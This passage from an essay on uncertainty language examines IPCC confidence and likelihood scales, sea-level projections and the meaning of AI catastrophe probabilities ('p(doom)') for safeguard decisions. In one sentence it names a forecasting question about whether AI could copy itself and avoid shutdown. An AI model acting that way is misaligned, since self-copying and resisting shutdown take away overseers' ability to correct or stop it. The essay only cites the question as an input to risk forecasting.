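Suppose hydrologists are 80 per cent sure that a river's chance of flooding in any year is below 10 per cent. They could report that a flood is "very unlikely (high confidence)", with high confidence defined as a credence of at least 0.8 that the chance lies in the stated range. Harris accepts that this is coherent, and Helgeson and colleagues encourage this reading when they call likelihoods "the scientific estimate of chances". But the reading makes confidence an ordinary probability, which the IPCC's guidance forbids. It is also open to Woodbury's argument that second-order probabilities reduce to a single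 probability.

Harris's own objection is that most climate probabilities do not describe chances. Studies based on the warming record, for example, estimate ECS roughly as

ECS = *F* × Δ*T* / (Δ*Q* − Δ*N*)

Here *F* is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, Δ*T* is the warming so far, Δ*Q* is the change in heating that caused it, and Δ*N* is the part of that heating that the planet is still absorbing. Take illustrative values of 3.9 watts per square metre for *F*, 1°C for Δ*T* and 0.6 watts for Δ*N*. The answer then depends on Δ*Q*:

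| Δ*Q* (watts per square metre) | ECS |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8°C |
| 2.2 | 2.4°C |
| 1.6 | 3.9°C |

Scientists don't know Δ*Q* well, because particles from pollution reflect sunlight and offset part of the heating from greenhouse gases. A *Monte Carlo* study therefore draws thousands of values for the uncertain quantities and counts how often each ECS results. Harris points out that researchers often acknowledge the distributions they draw from are subjective. The resulting curve for ECS reflects how little they know about the particles, rather than any randomness in whether ECS is 1.8°C or 3.9°C.

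Harris also cites Eric Winsberg, who argues in *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018) that reading IPCC likelihoods as chances misunderstands climate science, where chances often play little or no part. This is convincing for ECS but less so for next year's rainfall. Natural variability gives something like a chance of a given rainfall, although any published figure will also reflect ignorance about the climate model that produced it.

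### If likelihoods are credences on all the evidence

On the reading Harris finds more plausible, each function in the family is a credence function that the authors could reasonably have, given everything they know. More than one function can be reasonable because the evidence does not determine which credences to start with, or exactly how probable each hypothesis makes each observation.

Harris's example is a 2020 study by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, one of the first to combine several lines of evidence about ECS into a single Bayesian result. They acknowledged that their calculation used "one particular prior", treated the lines of evidence as independent and made no allowance for "unknown unknowns". They tried other priors and suggested that later studies should also vary how they model each line of evidence. Each variation would produce another credence function, so one can imagine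 collecting the results and sorting them by plausibility.

Harris replies that hardly any of these functions exist. Few studies combine all the evidence even for ECS, which scientists have been estimating probabilistically for decades, and even fewer do so for monsoon or hurricane rainfall. Sherwood and colleagues also did not suggest sorting the alternatives. As Harris reads them, they hoped that better assumptions would change the answer only modestly.

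She also says, too strongly, that nobody has tried to distinguish in a principled way between credence functions that are all consistent with the evidence. Gärdenfors and Sahlin ranked functions by reliability in 1982, and Hill's updating rule removes those that gave too low a probability to what happened. But Gärdenfors and Sahlin's model takes the ranking as given, and Hill's rule helps only when the functions make noticeably different predictions. If two functions differ over whether ancient climates and the warming record are independent evidence, they may fit the data about equally well. IPCC authors would then have to judge the independence assumption itself, and Harris is right that they have no agreed rule for doing so.

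Helgeson and colleagues say that confidence expresses something like Keynes's weight of evidence, in which they include the quantity, quality and diversity of the evidence behind a claim. Harris's most direct objection is that if every function in the family is a response to the total evidence, the same evidence lies behind all of them. She concludes that every subset of the family must then receive the same confidence level, so the subsets cannot be ranked by confidence.

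This is a good objection to saying that the ranking is by weight. Authors gain no evidence by writing "below 33 per cent" instead of "below 10 per cent". But the same evidence can support one statement better than another. When 5 of 10 draws from one of Hill's 20-ball urns were red, the probability that at least 40 per cent of the balls were red was 0.81. Given the same draws and assumptions, the probability that at least 10 per cent were red was above 0.999.

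Helgeson and colleagues similarly point out that some studies are too rough to show that a probability is below 10 per cent but good enough to show that it is below 33 per cent, so the weaker statement can have more studies in its favour. Harris overlooks this because she asks how much evidence lies behind a set of functions, whereas the proposal grades the evidence for a statement. However, this defence relies on degrees of support for probability statements, which are much closer to second-order probabilities than weight is. They avoid Woodbury's argument only because they are not numerical.

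Another of their examples does involve weight in Keynes's own sense. The IPCC gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C as its range for ECS in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, while the research behind that range kept growing. Harris's objection does not apply here, because the evidence changed while the statement stayed the same. A higher confidence rating in 2013 than in 1990 would have given readers information that the range could not.

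Harris considers connecting weight with the levels of a ranking by adding more evidence at each level. Anna's credence that ECS is below 2°C, for example, was 0.1 after one result and 0.012 after two. If the lowest level used one result and the next used both, the first set would contain 0.1 and the second 0.012. Neither set contains the other, so they could not form a confidence ranking. And once Anna has both results, 0.1 is no longer her credence at any level of confidence.

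### Distributions that are nobody's belief

The IPCC's authors could instead start with the probability curves in published studies. In their ECS example, Bradley and colleagues assumed that the curves had a particular shape, citing the IPCC's 2007 survey of published estimates to justify this. Harris infers that they expect IPCC authors to sort published curves into confidence levels. She objects that most of these curves are based on only part of the evidence, so they don't represent anyone's beliefs about ECS, even those of the scientists who produced them.

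An invented example shows why this matters. One study uses ancient climates and gives a bell curve for ECS centred on 3.5°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. Another uses the warming record and gives a curve of the same width centred on 2.5°C. If the two results are independent, and the studies started by treating all values in the relevant range as equally probable, Bayes' theorem gives a narrower curve centred on 3°C:

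| Evidence | Centre | Standard deviation | Probability that ECS exceeds 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 3.5°C | 1.0°C | 16% |
| Warming record | 2.5°C | 1.0°C | 2.3% |
| Both | 3.0°C | 0.7°C | 1.7% |

An author who put the two published curves into a set would report a probability of about 2 to 16 per cent. The probability given all the evidence is below that range. Nobody who accepts both results should have a credence of 16 per cent, however low their confidence in it.

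A referee suggested to Harris that one could treat each curve as the opinion of an imperfect expert and use confidence to show which experts are more reliable. She replied that a curve based on a fragment of the evidence is not an opinion about ECS at all. Sherwood and colleagues likewise wrote that scientists must combine the strands of evidence because none is conclusive by itself.

Harris is right about curves that differ because they use different evidence. But when two teams analyse the same evidence with different models, multiplying their curves together would count that evidence twice. The gap between the curves shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. The referee's suggestion makes more sense in this case, because each curve is a rival answer to the whole question.

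### The authors' reply

In their reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (*Climatic Change*, 2025), Bradley, Helgeson and Hill attribute Harris's recommendation against the proposal to two misunderstandings. The first concerns the practice of gaining confidence by giving up precision. They defend this practice and blame opposition to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that they consider unsuited to the IPCC. The second is her belief that they are committed to a particular procedure for producing confidence judgements. They deny this and add that the Sixth Assessment Report used a version of the procedure she criticises.

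Their denial about procedure fits what they wrote in 2018. Their proposal then required only that some family of nested sets could represent the published findings, and they expected a consistency check to involve at most two sets. It did not require full probability curves. For example, authors can represent the finding that monsoons are "likely" to begin early or at about the same time as now with two outcomes, giving at least 66 per cent to "early or little change" and at most 33 per cent to a substantial delay. So the shortage of complete credence functions for monsoon rainfall is a smaller obstacle than Harris suggests. The charge that published curves are nobody's belief also applies to only one way of building the sets. But their denial still leaves it unclear how authors should decide which functions belong at which level.

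The disagreement about precision is harder to settle. Hill's theory lets people raise their confidence by making their probabilities vaguer, without learning anything, and Harris thinks this is a sign of confusion. An orthodox Bayesian accepts that someone can be surer that a stranger is under 60 than that he is under 40, because the stranger has an actual age to be right or wrong about. But she denies that she can become surer of her own probability by stating it more vaguely, since she thinks the evidence and her starting credences have already determined it.

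Whether her standard suits the IPCC depends on whose probability is at issue. The requirement of total evidence applies to a person, and a team of authors summarising other people's studies need not share any starting credences. This is a reason not to insist that the IPCC have one credence. But it also weakens the proposal, because if the team has no shared credence, it is unclear in what sense it has a shared set of credences, ranked by how firmly it holds them.

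### Sea level at two levels of confidence

The best match for the use the reply mentions is the Sixth Assessment Report's treatment of sea level, which Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The largest doubts concern ice sheets, especially whether tall ice cliffs in Antarctica will collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The report therefore gives four probability distributions for global sea-level rise by 2100, each with a different treatment of the ice. Two use results from groups of ice-sheet models, the third uses a single Antarctic model that includes the collapse of ice cliffs, and the fourth uses a structured survey of experts.

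They then drew *probability boxes*, which show the lowest and highest values that a group of distributions gives at each percentile. One box covers the first two distributions and has medium confidence. They gave low confidence to a wider box covering all four, because they found limited evidence and low agreement about the additional processes.

This avoids the objection about fragments of evidence, since each distribution is for the whole rise in sea level. It also shows that IPCC authors can sort distributions into tiers and publish the results. But the labels run the opposite way from those in a confidence ranking, where the larger set has the higher confidence. Suppose the two groups of models give a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 0.9 and 1.0 metres, and the other two sources give the same chance of exceeding 1.3 and 1.6 metres (all invented figures):

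| Statement | True of | Label on the matching IPCC box | Level in a confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of more than 1.0 m is at most 17% | Two distributions | Medium | Lower |
| The chance of more than 1.6 m is at most 17% | All four | Low | Higher |

The second statement is safer because it allows for more ways the ice might behave. The IPCC graded the evidence about the processes in each box, while a ranking would grade the resulting statement. The two schemes are compatible only because the medium-confidence box concerns a narrower question. According to Kopp and colleagues, its "likely" range covers only the contribution of the included processes, and the IPCC gave the wider box no likelihood label.

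They also write that the sea-level chapter developed the idea of tiers independently, though others had recommended something similar. If this is the use Bradley and colleagues have in mind, it supports their claim that such a procedure is feasible, but not their interpretation of the confidence levels.

The reversed labels could mislead someone who follows Hill's maxim that higher stakes require more confidence. A planner siting a nuclear plant might look for the projection with the highest rating and find the narrow box. The IPCC advises the opposite. In its 2019 special report on the oceans and frozen regions, it noted that planners who can easily adapt later often prefer the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure also consider higher values, including some from lower-confidence methods such as surveys of experts. In a confidence ranking, this means using the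 larger set for higher stakes, as Hill recommends.

Lipscomb and co-authors (2025) propose instead that a scientific claim should guide near-term adaptation only after a diverse group of experts has judged that the evidence passes a confidence threshold. They think an influential projection of rapid ice loss from Antarctica did not pass. The threshold is a sensible test of the claim that the ice will collapse. But the claim that the sea will probably rise by less than a metre also relies on doubtful assumptions about ice, and the planner of a nuclear plant should be at least as reluctant to depend on it. She therefore has to decide which claim she needs high confidence in before she asks for it.

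For the year 2300, under very high emissions, the model with collapsing ice cliffs gives a sea level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. The IPCC left its readers to choose the probability that the ice cliffs will collapse as the model predicts. An orthodox Bayesian needs that probability to combine the ranges into one distribution, and her answer will depend mostly on it.

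### What the IPCC's numbers measure

Harris assumes that an IPCC likelihood is either a chance or a credence. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues from the statistics behind the reports that such likelihoods are generally neither.

One of his examples is the 2013 finding that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The range came from two studies that used *confidence intervals*, which belong to classical statistics and are unrelated to IPCC confidence levels. If researchers repeatedly applied a method for producing 90 per cent confidence intervals to fresh data, 90 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. It does not follow that anyone should have a credence of 0.9 that a particular interval contains it. If such a method gave a range for ECS entirely below zero, scientists would conclude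 that this interval was one of those that do not contain the true value.

The 2013 estimates of ECS, by contrast, came from Bayesian studies. Sometimes the IPCC combines Bayesian and classical results. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, a Bayesian study by Aurélien Ribes and colleagues gave 0.89–1.17°C, a classical one by Nathan Gillett and colleagues gave 0.92–1.30°C, and a third, by Karsten Haustein and colleagues, gave 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC reported 0.8–1.3°C as "likely", which was the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three. Because the IPCC chose the range this way, "likely" here is neither a classical error rate nor a probability that anyone reached by conditioning.

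Even the Bayesian figures are not the authors' own credences, because other scientists chose the priors, often to be as neutral as possible. Dethier quotes the climate statisticians Jonathan Rougier and Michel Crucifix, who wrote of IPCC reports that "no one owns the judgements in them". Dethier therefore proposes a "thin" interpretation, in which a likelihood is a score from 0 to 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method available. On this interpretation, "likely, high confidence" means that the method gives a score of at least 0.66 and that the authors consider the method reliable.

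On this interpretation, the confidence rating is not redundant, because it lets the authors report doubts about a method that the method's score doesn't include. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* similarly distinguishes direct uncertainty about a quantity, which likelihood expresses, from indirect uncertainty about the underlying evidence, which confidence expresses.

The drawback is that a policymaker cannot simply put the score into the expected utility formula. She has to form her own credence, using the whole report as evidence. Suppose that events with a reported probability of 5 per cent had happened 5 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 12 per cent of the time when it was medium (invented figures). An orthodox Bayesian who knew only this record should then use the reported probability and the confidence rating together to form a single credence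 in each event, 0.05 if confidence is high and 0.12 if it is medium.

Dethier means his account to describe what the IPCC does, and he leaves open whether it should do something else. The IPCC could publish what it considers the right credences given all the evidence, but it would then be interpreting climate science as well as summarising it. His account fits the warming estimates well, but it fits less well where authors rely on their own judgement, as the guidance allows, because a probability that comes from expert judgement is presumably somebody's credence.

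### Adjusting the likelihood, or dropping the confidence rating

The IPCC followed another practice for its 2013 range for greenhouse warming. The underlying studies gave 90 per cent intervals, which would normally count as "very likely", but the IPCC reported the range as only "likely" to allow for sources of error that the statistics had missed. An orthodox Bayesian would recommend this, because it includes the doubt about the method in the probability. If the IPCC had also lowered its confidence for the same reason, a cautious reader might have allowed for the same errors twice.

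Dethier suggests a rule for choosing between the two adjustments. Authors should lower the likelihood if they know that correcting a flaw would reduce the support for a finding, and lower only the confidence if they don't know which way the correction would go. An orthodox Bayesian can follow the first half of the rule, but in the second case she would still want to widen the distribution, because an error in an unknown direction usually makes extreme values more probable. Dethier expects to find exceptions to his rule in the reports, since their authors handle the two scales in different ways.

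*Unleashing Expert Judgment in Assessment* (2017), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, is the most comprehensive analysis of the Fifth Assessment Report's uncertainty terms, and it found the same inconsistency. In a passage that Helgeson and colleagues quote, it concludes that author teams used "a spectrum of approaches" to relate confidence to likelihood, often without making clear which approach they had used. It recommends that authors who can give a probability should preferably report only the likelihood.

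Reporting only a probability would remove the risk of counting the same doubts twice. It would suit readers who want one number, provided that authors put all their doubts into it. Helgeson and colleagues object that it would hide the growth in research between 1990 and 2013, because the range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was the same in both years. They also think that when two policies rest on equally likely findings, it is reasonable to prioritize the one with more evidence behind it. An orthodox Bayesian would reject the second argument unless more evidence might arrive before the decision, but she could accept the first. Helgeson and colleagues concede that authors could move confidence terms from the main text to the detailed account of how they reached a finding.

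Using the proposed ranking would change IPCC authors' work more than it might seem. Existing guidance has them judge confidence first and then, if confidence is high enough, assign a likelihood. If they settle their confidence about "ECS above 6°C" before mentioning a probability, the rating can't depend on how precise the probability is, so they can't give an imprecise probability more confidence than a precise one. To use the ranking, they would have to state the probability first and then rate their confidence in it, as Hill recommends.

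### How authors and readers use the two scales

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, analysed the language of the special reports that the IPCC published after the Fifth Assessment Report and interviewed IPCC authors. The use of confidence terms, which had grown in earlier reports, was still growing, and the interviewees described persistent confusion about how to interpret the scales. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to test the calibration of language models, cites Janzwood as evidence that authors have broadly adopted the confidence scale, and describes the statements as coherently labelled. Broad adoption does not establish coherence, because teams may interpret the scales differently, and "medium confidence" could then mean different things in different chapters.

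The sea-level projections also provide some evidence about readers. In 2013 the IPCC took ranges that contained 90 per cent of the model results and, allowing for flaws in the models, called them "likely". The authors meant that there was roughly a one-third probability that sea-level rise would fall outside the range. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used the projections without an IPCC author on the team:

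| Probability that the assessment gave to the "likely" range | Number of assessments |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 66–100%, the official definition | 1 |
| About 66%, as the IPCC authors intended | 0 |

The four assessments that used 90 per cent in effect undid the correction. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two ends, they put the chance of a rise above the range at 5 per cent instead of the intended figure of about 17 per cent, which is a big difference for someone designing a sea wall.

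The confidence statement did little better. The IPCC had added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea further, with medium confidence that the extra rise this century would not exceed several tenths of a metre. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for additional Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason. Five documents are too few to show how readers in general behave, but these readers were specialists writing official assessments. Kopp and colleagues say that such cases helped persuade the IPCC to print the low-confidence projections in the same tables as the others in its Sixth Assessment Report. The team that wrote a report for the State of Maryland had worried about the opposite mistake, and moved its lower-confidence projections from the tables into the text so that readers would not treat the two kinds as equally well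 supported.

Some scholars read confidence as a probability despite the official ban. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should routinely use "more likely than not" because courts use that standard, and it treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent. This reading may be harmless when a finding has only a confidence level, but it would turn "very likely below 5°C (medium confidence)" into either two conflicting probabilities for one claim or a second-order probability.

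Intelligence analysts face the same problem with a slightly different scale. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces definitions in which high confidence generally means that a judgement relies on good information from several sources, and low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. These levels grade the sources and the reasoning. An analyst who widened "a 70 per cent chance" to "a 50 to 90 per cent chance" would still have the same sources, so these definitions would give her no obvious reason to raise her confidence, though she might raise it in a confidence ranking.

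Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in US intelligence agencies, bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's finding about 5°C would break that rule. Separate sentences make it harder to mistake one rating for the other, but analysts must still make clear whether they are confident in the event, its probability or their sources.

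## What "10 per cent, low confidence" would mean for AI catastrophe

*p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), individual experts' figures range from effectively zero to near certainty. Few of these figures come with anything like the IPCC's confidence levels, but many experts indicate in other ways how firm their figures are, such as by giving a range, a condition or a warning.

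### Published figures

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The sceptics were mostly *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic began with a 0.10 per cent probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 25 per cent. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Many people in both groups stressed that they were not making confident predictions about distant events. So either group could have added "low confidence" to its number, and a reader could not have known from that whether to raise or lower the number.

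An earlier tournament by the same institute, in 2022, found a smaller gap. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the superforecasters' median forecasts for this century were 2.1 per cent for an AI-caused catastrophe and 0.38 per cent for extinction, while the AI experts' were 12 and 3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because some of the 1,321 people who answered gave very high figures.

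The closest match to "10 per cent" comes from a survey conducted in May and June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gives a 10 per cent probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 per cent if progress is slow. A global catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period.

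Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, showing them the group's anonymous answers between rounds. For 18 of the 24, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 per cent. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This warning is a kind of confidence statement, but it applies equally to all 24 risks, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

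Some individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its opening summary describes the state of the evidence in ordinary sentences. It says that evidence on AI's risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". It also says that harms from scams and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. It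 describes three outcomes for AI progress up to 2030 as "plausible": a slowdown, continuation at the recent rate and dramatic acceleration. Since these outcomes exclude one another, "plausible" can't mean "probable" for all of them. It is closer to plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory, which can be high for several rival outcomes at once.

### Thin evidence, disagreement and vague events

"Low confidence" in a p(doom) could be a comment on the evidence, on the experts or on the question itself.

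Evidence can be thin even for one person thinking alone. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low estimate of extinction risk. But that estimate would describe current AI, and the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet.

If "low confidence" means that experts disagree, it describes the group rather than any one expert's belief. In the study of sceptics and concerned experts, the final medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and their simple average is almost exactly 10 per cent. A report could say "10 per cent, low confidence" even though the typical member of each group believed nothing close to 10 per cent. Combining the medians by logarithmic pooling instead gives 1.7 per cent. A reader who knew only that the experts disagreed could not tell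 which method had produced the reported figure.

More evidence won't necessarily end a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would bring the sceptical and concerned groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

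A confidence interval can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around their figure for dangerous capabilities. It measures how precisely they estimated the average opinion of experts like theirs. With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, even if none of them knew anything new about AI.

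A figure may also be uncertain because nobody has said exactly what it is a probability of. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even studies that define their terms carefully are asking about very different events:

| Study | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
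| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |

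A loss of slightly over $100 billion with no deaths would count as catastrophic in the second row but not in the third. A war that killed half of humanity would not count in the fourth row if the survivors eventually recovered. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30 per cent and the concerned group's to 40. Much of the 250-fold gap therefore reflected disagreement about which disaster might happen and when.

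Research could strengthen thin evidence, and a better definition could fix a vague event, but the experts might still disagree after both. If a report labels all three problems "low confidence", readers can't tell which one applies.

### What the speaker might mean

Suppose Maya writes, "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 (low confidence)", and means the event in the third row of the table. Her statement commits her to different claims under different accounts of confidence.

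If she is an orthodox Bayesian and the rating is redundant, she has a credence of 0.10 and must treat the AI risk exactly like a known 10 per cent risk of the same harm. Her doubts have already affected the number. This applies even if the number is an average of very different possibilities. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in a model that gives a 1 per cent risk and 0.1 in a model that gives 91 per cent. Her credence in a catastrophe is then

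0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

although she thinks that the model with the 1 per cent risk is probably right. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to presenting such estimates as averages. The essay's best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, but it says that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and it prefers to show the whole distribution. A distribution does tell readers more. But if Maya has to decide whether to pay for protection, an orthodox Bayesian will tell her to use the average, because the less probable model is where most of the danger lies.

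If "low confidence" means that her credence is fragile, Maya is committed to saying what would change it. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of how informative a question about the near future might be. In both, the event in question has a 20 per cent probability:

| Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 7.5 percentage points |
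| 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.9 percentage points |

The expected change in each row is zero, as it must be for anyone who updates by conditioning. The concerned expert's 25 per cent estimate moves further in percentage points, but the sceptic's 1 per cent estimate moves further relative to its size, by about 95 per cent on average compared with 30 per cent for the expert's. Which estimate is more fragile therefore depends on how one measures the change, and anyone who rates fragility in a report should state which measure they use.

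If Maya means a range, she doesn't have a credence of 0.10. She might consider every probability from 2 to 30 per cent compatible with her evidence, and have chosen 10 because people expect a number. She could then reasonably have no preference between removing the AI risk and removing a known 9 per cent risk of the same harm, whereas someone with a credence of 0.10 would have to prefer removing the AI risk.

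Maya might instead mean that she is mostly ignorant. In Lohn's notation, her triplet could be [0.01, 0.09, 0.90], with 0.01 for the evidence that there will be a catastrophe, 0.09 for the evidence against it, and 0.90 for her ignorance. Her belief in a catastrophe is then 0.01 and its plausibility is 0.91. Lohn's formula turns this triplet into 10 per cent, but dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, as Smets does, gives 46 per cent. This reading commits Maya to a description of her evidence, but the 10 per cent also depends on a convention, which she should state.

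On Hill's account, "10 per cent, low confidence" is the most precise of several statements ranked by confidence. Maya might say 10 per cent with low confidence, 2 to 30 per cent with medium confidence and 0.1 to 60 per cent with high confidence. Her published sentence would then leave out the two wider statements, which she is also committed to and holds more firmly.

A few questions would help to find out which she means:

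| Possible meaning | Question for Maya | Answer that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Would you treat this exactly like a known 10 per cent risk? | "Yes, whatever was at stake" |
| Fragile | What might you learn by 2030, and what would your figure be then? | "Probably 2 per cent, but possibly 30" |
| A range | Would you rather remove this risk or a known 9 per cent risk? What about a known 11 per cent risk? | "I can't choose in either case" |
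| Mostly ignorance | How strong is the evidence for a catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence against it? | "There is very little of either" |
| Sharpest statement in a ranking | What would you say with high confidence? | "Only that it's between 0.1 and 60 per cent" |

Some of these answers are compatible. For instance, an orthodox Bayesian could give the first two together. She would then be using "low confidence" to tell other people something that doesn't affect her own bets.

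### Whether to pay for a safeguard

Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce utility by 100 units, and that a safeguard would remove the risk completely but reduce utility by 5 units. The safeguard is worth adopting if the probability of a catastrophe without it is above 5 per cent. With a credence of 0.10, Maya expects to lose 10 units without the safeguard and 5 with it, so under expected utility theory she should adopt it.

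If she has the confidence ranking above, the result depends on her decision rule and on how much confidence she thinks the decision requires:

| Confidence required | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the safeguard | Maximin | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 10 | Buy | Buy |
| Medium | 0.02–0.30 | 2–30 | Buy | No verdict |
| High | 0.001–0.60 | 0.1–60 | Buy | No verdict |

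Under maximin, the most Maya would pay for the safeguard rises from 10 units to 30 and then 60 as the required confidence increases. Unanimity doesn't determine whether she should buy it at medium confidence, because doing nothing is better if the probability is 0.02 and buying is better if it is 0.30.

The table assumes that Maya knows exactly what the safeguard would cost. That may be roughly true of safety tests, but it is much less plausible for a long pause in AI development, which could delay new medicines or give an advantage to a less careful developer. Suppose her estimate of the cost is still 5 at low and medium confidence, but at high confidence she can say only that the expected cost is between 5 and 70. The worst expected loss is now 70 with the safeguard and 60 without it, so under maximin she should not buy the safeguard.

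Giving some weight to the best case still leads to rejecting the safeguard. The lowest expected loss is 5 with the safeguard and 0.1 without it, so the safeguard does worse at both ends of the range and under any weighting of the two. Yet some members of the set strongly favour buying it, such as a 60 per cent probability of catastrophe combined with a cost of 5, so requiring unanimity again gives no verdict.

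An orthodox Bayesian has to average over the possible costs as she did over the risks. If she thinks the safeguard will cost either 5 or 70, she should buy it as long as her credence in 70 is below about 8 per cent, because above that its expected cost exceeds 10. She needs that credence to decide what to do, though she will find it hard to justify.

### Ignoring the figure, or playing safe

People draw opposite conclusions from low confidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an EA Forum post, argues that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores". Others conclude that we should take precautions when we know so little about a possible catastrophe.

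Dismissing the 10 per cent figure would mean not buying the safeguard, which makes sense in terms of expected utility only if the probability is below 5 per cent. Maya doesn't believe that with any level of confidence, because her best estimate is 10 per cent. She would be replacing her low-confidence estimate with a figure in which she has no confidence.

One could still defend inaction by adding that governments should do nothing unless the case for acting is good at every probability they take seriously. Under Unanimity and this default, Maya should not buy when the decision requires medium or high confidence. But if the default were to keep an existing safeguard unless the case for scrapping it was good at every one of those probabilities, she should keep it. Low confidence therefore only leaves the choice open, and the default determines the answer.

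Low confidence in the risk supports precaution only if Maya knows more about the harm the precaution might do than about the risk itself. Under maximin, she should adopt the safeguard if its harm is fixed at 5, but not if its harm could reach 70. This is a good reason to begin with safeguards whose harms are small and familiar, but it doesn't show that more drastic ones are a mistake.

If "low confidence" means that Maya's credence is fragile, she may do better to wait. Suppose tests planned for the next few years would take her credence to 0.30 with a probability of 2/7, and to 0.02 with a probability of 5/7. The average is still 0.10. If the safeguard costs exactly 5, she would buy it in the first case and not in the second, so her expected loss is

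2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2 = 2.9

compared with 5 if she buys it now. Waiting saves about 2.1 units, but only if the safeguard will still work later and the delay adds less than about 2 percentage points of risk. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent if progress is rapid, which would leave a little room for waiting. A safeguard that takes ten years to build would leave none.

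In both of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, waiting for the answer would be worth nothing, because neither estimate could cross the break-even point of 5 per cent. The estimate of 25 per cent could fall no lower than 6.2 per cent, and the estimate of 1 per cent could rise no higher than 3.37 per cent.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on figures like Maya's, however she qualifies them. They say that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic has to appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers can use past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of smaller impacts and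 some physics, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

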